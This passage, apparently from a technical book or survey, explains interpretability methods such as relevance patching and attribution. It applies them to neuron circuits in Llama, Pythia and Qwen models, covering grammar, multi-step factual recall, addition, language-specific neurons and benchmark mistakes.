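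In GPT-2 Small, attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output on the indirect-object task, and backup heads take over when researchers disable them. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.14 for the primary name movers and 0.74 for the backups when they patched without controlling for this compensation. They then held randomly chosen downstream components at their original values, so that these could not compensate, and averaged over many such choices. This gave 1.16 for the primaries and 0.60 for the backups. A shortcut that perfectly reproduced activation patching without this control would therefore have ranked the backups above the primaries.

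The benchmark offers more direct evidence that single-component effects make a poor target. In tests by Edin and colleagues, exact patching of one connection at a time did well on GPT-2, with a CPR of 2.30. But on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5 0.5B, two approximations found better circuits than exact patching did. Exact patching reached a CPR of only 1.21, while attribution patching with integrated gradients reached 1.63 and GIM reached 2.02. The gap was wider on CMD, where lower is better, with exact patching at 0.49 and both approximations at 0.02.

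Testing every combination of components is infeasible, since GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads alone have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead train a ranking on sampled sets of heads. They start with large sets, which can reveal joint effects, then shrink them to distinguish between individual heads. They judge the ranking partly by patching the whole circuit at once and measuring how much of the behaviour disappears. On five tasks in three models, their rankings did better by this measure than those from attribution patching with integrated gradients, and at least as well as those from exact patching of single heads.

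## Single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

The benchmark in the last section ranks connections between large components, such as attention heads and whole MLPs. In their study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) applied relevance patching to individual MLP neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

In each of the model's 32 layers, the MLP reads a vector $x$ from the residual stream and computes

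$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x),\qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h .$$

Here $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The 14,336 numbers in $h$ are the MLP's activations, and the 4,096 numbers in $m$ are its outputs, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues scored the activations, whereas earlier circuit studies that used neurons as a baseline had scored the outputs.

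A circuit is much smaller if we count activations rather than outputs. Suppose only one neuron is active, and it writes 3 to the first output and 4 to the second. Keeping its effect takes one unit if we count activations but two if we count outputs. In Llama, one neuron can write to all 4,096 outputs.

The individual outputs also have no special status, because one could rotate the output vector, undo the rotation in the layers that read it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. One can't do this with the activations because the SiLU acts on each entry separately, which makes training more likely to align useful signals with single neurons.

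### Why the scores are conserved

The backward pass uses the rules from the attention section, which leave the forward pass unchanged. The rules freeze the normalization divisors, the attention weights and the sigmoid factor in each SiLU, and they halve the gradient at the product inside the MLP. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) halves the gradient without changing the product $p$ by writing it as $\tfrac12 p$ plus a frozen copy of $\tfrac12 p$.

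With these factors frozen, normalization and attention are linear functions without a constant term. For such functions, the gradient-times-activation scores add up to the output exactly. The MLP is different because it multiplies two linear functions of the same input. With the sigmoid factors held at $s$,

$$h(x) = s\odot(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad h(cx) = c^2\,h(x).$$

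Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i} = 2h .$$

Without a correction, every path through an MLP would therefore double the relevance, and halving the gradient restores the total.

For example, let $x = (1, 2)$, and let a neuron's gate be $x_1 + x_2 = 3$ and its other factor $2x_1 + x_2 = 4$. The sigmoid of 3 is about 0.953, so the activation is $0.953 \times 12 = 11.43$. The uncorrected scores are 9.53 for $x_1$ and 13.34 for $x_2$, which sum to twice the activation. Halving them gives 4.76 and 6.67, which sum to the activation, 11.43.

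The total is conserved only if one also counts the relevance that passes along the residual stream, because the neurons of a single layer hold only the part that went through that layer's MLP. Scores from different layers also overlap. If a neuron in layer 5 contributes through a neuron in layer 10, both scores include that contribution. The proof assumes a reference of zero, so it doesn't cover scores for pairs of prompts.

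### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

The main test was the subject-verb agreement task from the last section, with sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". It used four sentence patterns, each with 300 training pairs and 40 held-out pairs. The two sentences in a pair differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. The output to be explained was the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

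Arora and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over the training pairs and kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit. They counted the same neuron at two word positions as two units. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness and completeness on the held-out pairs, again setting the ablated neurons to their mean activations.

The scores were first computed with integrated gradients, using the version that interpolates the hidden activations. With these scores, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of outputs that performed equally well, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Relevance patching closed that gap, reaching near-perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons. It needed one backward pass per example, while integrated gradients used ten.

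Relevance patching also improved the circuits of MLP outputs and of the residual stream. It slightly improved the circuits of autoencoder features for MLP outputs, but not for the residual stream. Activations still outperformed outputs in two Gemma 2 models, and when the training data contained single sentences instead of pairs, with zero as the reference.

The comparison with features is probably fair to the features, and perhaps favors them, because the test allowed an autoencoder's reconstruction error into the circuit as a separate node. Such a node can carry a lot of information while adding very little to the node count. The comparison with integrated gradients is weaker evidence about conductance, which the experiment didn't include.

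Two hundred neurons is a small fraction of the roughly 459,000 per word position, but the test makes the task easier in two ways. Mean activations preserve whatever the sentences have in common, such as that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. The ablation also leaves the attention heads running, which can still carry that difference from the subject to the verb.

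Many of the neurons make sense for the task. In a larger circuit of 500 nodes, the neurons at the subject were mostly in the middle layers and responded to grammatical number. One of them fires on plural nouns in several languages. The neurons at the last word before the verb were in late layers and tracked the form of the coming verb.

### Edges between neurons

A list of neurons doesn't show which ones feed which. To score an edge from a source neuron $s$ to a target neuron $t$, Arora and colleagues used the same backward pass but started it at the target:

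$$\mathrm{Flow}_{s\to t} = \frac{h_s\;\partial h_t/\partial h_s}{h_t}\,R_t .$$

The fraction is the source's share of the target's activation, and $R_t$ is the target's relevance, so the result is the part of the explained output that is attributed to that edge.

The derivative can include only the direct effect of $s$ on $t$, or also its indirect effect through neurons in between. Suppose $s = 2$ feeds a middle neuron $n = 3s = 6$, the target is $t = s + n = 8$, and $t$ has a relevance of 4.

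| Edge into $t$ | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| From $s$ | 1 | 4 |
| From $n$ | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 7 |

The total effect correctly attributes all of $t$ to $s$, since $t$ would be zero without $s$. But a diagram whose edges are total effects counts the route through $n$ twice. Blocking the gradient at the MLPs between source and target gives direct effects, which avoid this double counting.

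To keep the edge test manageable, the researchers started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which allow up to about 500,000 edges per example. They kept the strongest edges and dropped any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing edges. Direct effects gave the best circuits, which reached more than 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. Total effects and ten-step integrated gradients did worse. The paper describes 100,000 edges as 10% of the candidates, but that would be 20% of the 500,000 it counts.

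This is weaker evidence about edges than the earlier test was about neurons, because the evaluation seems to ablate only the neurons that drop out of the circuit. A wrong edge between two neurons that both stay in would therefore not affect the result. A circuit with 100,000 edges is also too large for anyone to read.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the best-known part of the study, Arora and colleagues ask a chat version of the model, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had traced how a model answered a question of this kind in 2025 using cross-layer transcoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to imitate a model's MLPs with sparser units. Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether they could find the same steps in ordinary neurons.

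They attributed the sum of the five highest logits to individual neurons and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum. This rule leaves out neurons with negative scores, which work against the top five tokens. It also doesn't select specifically for neurons that favor Austin, because a neuron that raises all five logits equally can score well.

The researchers also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in every dataset and at many word positions. The exclusion is reasonable, and it partly makes up for the zero reference. A neuron that is always active gets a large score when the reference is zero, even if its activation hardly varies between questions. If the reference were its mean activation, such a neuron would score close to zero and would not need to be removed.

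This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, the same categories that the Anthropic study had found. The descriptions came from earlier work in which a language model wrote 20 candidates for each neuron and a second model chose the one that best predicted the neuron's activations.

To test the groups one at a time, they multiplied each group's activations by a number between $-4$ and 4, chosen separately for that group, and recorded the model's new top answer.

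| Group | Neurons | Layers | Top answer after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Changed |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Changed to capitals of other states |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | Unchanged |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Changed |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Changed |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Changed |

They report that the changes fit the groups' names. The Texas result is the most convincing because the model still named state capitals, but not the right state's. The "state" group had no effect on the top answer, although each of its six neurons had passed the relevance threshold. These neurons may have affected the answers' probabilities without changing their order, or other neurons may have made them unnecessary for this question.

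The group names are approximate. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. A multiplier of $-4$ pushes a neuron well outside its normal range, so repeating the test on random groups of the same size would help show how specific the effects are.

The researchers also tested the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions in the dataset. This neuron is described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2, a much milder intervention. In most questions, changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from Austin to Texas.

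### Neurons whose descriptions miss their role

The same study's work on addition shows that choosing neurons by their descriptions is risky. The researchers gave the model all 10,000 addition problems that pair two numbers from 0 to 99, and looked for neurons whose relevance depended on the last digit of the answer. One neuron's score separated sums ending in 1 from all other sums almost perfectly (AUC 0.999), but its automatic description mentions the word "and" before lists. Another neuron marks sums ending in 7, but its description is about years in texts on US presidents.

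As a check, Arora and colleagues searched for neurons tied to the remainder after division by other numbers. They found almost none, apart from one for odd sums and one for multiples of 5, so the last-digit neurons are unlikely to have turned up by chance in a large search. But a person selecting neurons by description would have discarded most of the last-digit neurons, so some of the 234 neurons left out of the Dallas diagram may matter as much as the 23 in it.

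### A grammar circuit during training

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used relevance patching to track subject-verb agreement during the training of Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M. They used 400 pairs of sentences of the form "The key to the cabinet" to score neurons and 192 pairs for testing.

They treated the scores as hypotheses and checked them with two interventions. The first set the chosen neurons to their mean activations and measured how much of the preference for the right verb disappeared. The second copied in activations from the sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number and measured how far the preference moved towards that sentence's verb. For each checkpoint, they estimated how many top-ranked neurons at the subject were needed to reach 50% on both measures.

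| Training step | Neurons needed in Pythia-1B | Leading attention head |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | Layer 15, head 7 |
| 5,000 | 83 | Layer 15, head 7 |
| 8,000 | 42 | Layer 15, head 7 |
| 18,000 | 21 | Layer 13, head 7 |
| 50,000 | 41 | Layer 13, head 7 |
| 143,000 | 31 | Layer 13, head 7 |

The model's accuracy was already 99% at step 2,000 and ended at 95%, so the circuit shrank and moved to another head long after the behaviour had settled. Eight of the ten smaller runs also ended with far fewer neurons than at step 2,000. In the other two, the number of neurons jumped back up when training briefly became unstable.

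The researchers built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head for the final Pythia-1B. They started with top-scoring neurons, added a few that another method had identified, and removed three that made little difference.

| Components | Preference lost when set to means | Shift when swapped |
|---|---|---|
| The head alone | 67% | 68% |
| The head and 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
| The head and all MLP neurons on its route | 83% | 88% |

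The 18 neurons supply about 70% of what the full MLP layers add to the head, with about 1/6,000 as many neurons. On 80 Wikipedia sentences, the circuit scored 73% and 82%. It failed when an adverb came just before the verb.

The table also shows that a circuit containing only neurons can miss most of the effect, which here comes from the attention head. Yao and colleagues found the heads by intervening on each one in turn. Relevance patching can't show which neurons made a head attend to a particular word, because it freezes the attention weights. The Dallas circuit has the same gap, since heads must bring information about Dallas to the position of the answer.

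Relevance patching and eight-step integrated gradients agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings. Relevance patching took 40 seconds and integrated gradients about two minutes. Rankings by direct effect and by total effect shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024, so the order of the leading neurons is much more reliable than the exact membership of a large circuit.

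### Neurons for particular languages

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, used AttnLRP to look for neurons in Llama 2 7B that matter for one language in particular. They computed each neuron's relevance on many texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, and measured how strongly it was concentrated in a few texts using kurtosis:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the relevance $R$. They selected neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others.

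Kurtosis doesn't measure how much a neuron contributes overall. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. A neuron whose relevance alternates between 8 and 10 has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value, although it contributes far more.

To check the selection, Le and Li set each group of neurons to zero and retested the model on a multiple-choice exam in each language. They did the same with random groups of equal size.

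| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| English group | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Chinese group | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Vietnamese group | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, size of English group | 42.5% | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| Random, size of Chinese group | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Random, size of Vietnamese group | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |

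The English and Vietnamese groups clearly matter more than random neurons, but they aren't specific to one language. Removing the Vietnamese group lowered scores by 15 points in Vietnamese and 11 in English. Removing the Chinese group hurt Chinese less than removing random neurons did. Removing groups chosen by an earlier method, based on how often neurons are active, had almost no effect in any language.

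On open-ended questions, the results for two of the groups were reversed. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese answers most, and removing the Vietnamese neurons hurt English answers more than Vietnamese ones. The best evidence for specificity comes from the chat version of the model, where removing the same Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese exam score from 40.7% to 28.7% and the English score only from 47.2% to 44.3%.

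### Tracing a model's mistakes

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied AttnLRP to mistakes on standard benchmarks. They explained the logit of the first wrong token minus the logit of a token that would have led back toward a correct answer. Only about a fifth of 926 failures had a clear pair of such tokens.

In one case, a small Qwen3 model used a comma even though the prompt forbade commas. The word "commas" in the prompt had no negative relevance for this mistake, but in a larger model from the same family it had clearly negative relevance for the comma. Giving too little weight to a relevant word was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

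In the check, masking about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough, on average, to turn the model away from the wrong token. This supports the token scores but doesn't test the paths through the hidden layers. Those paths connect whole hidden states, with the relevance of each state's units added together, because a graph of single neurons would take too much computation for prompts that averaged 12,000 tokens on one benchmark.

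Many mathematical mistakes remained unexplained at this level. In one, the model wrote a wrong digit while estimating $(1.0175)^{20}$. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining this mistake may require following individual neurons. The last-digit neurons in Llama make that plausible, at least for simple sums.

### Circuits too large to read

Even a question as short as the Dallas one produced 257 neurons, which Arora and colleagues list as their first limitation. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automates the manual sorting. It builds a profile of each neuron's attributions, clusters the neurons and uses a language model to describe each cluster.

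*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method, in which a language model groups the neurons directly from their descriptions. In 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, the model produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. By automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. The model also annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text, and a second model flagged the ones worth a person's time.

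This method starts from the descriptions, so it would probably miss the last-digit neurons, just as a person would. Clustering by attributions could find them, because their relevance varies with the last digit regardless of what their descriptions mention. With either method, a group with a sensible name still needs to be tested with an intervention, as the "state" neurons in the Dallas circuit showed.
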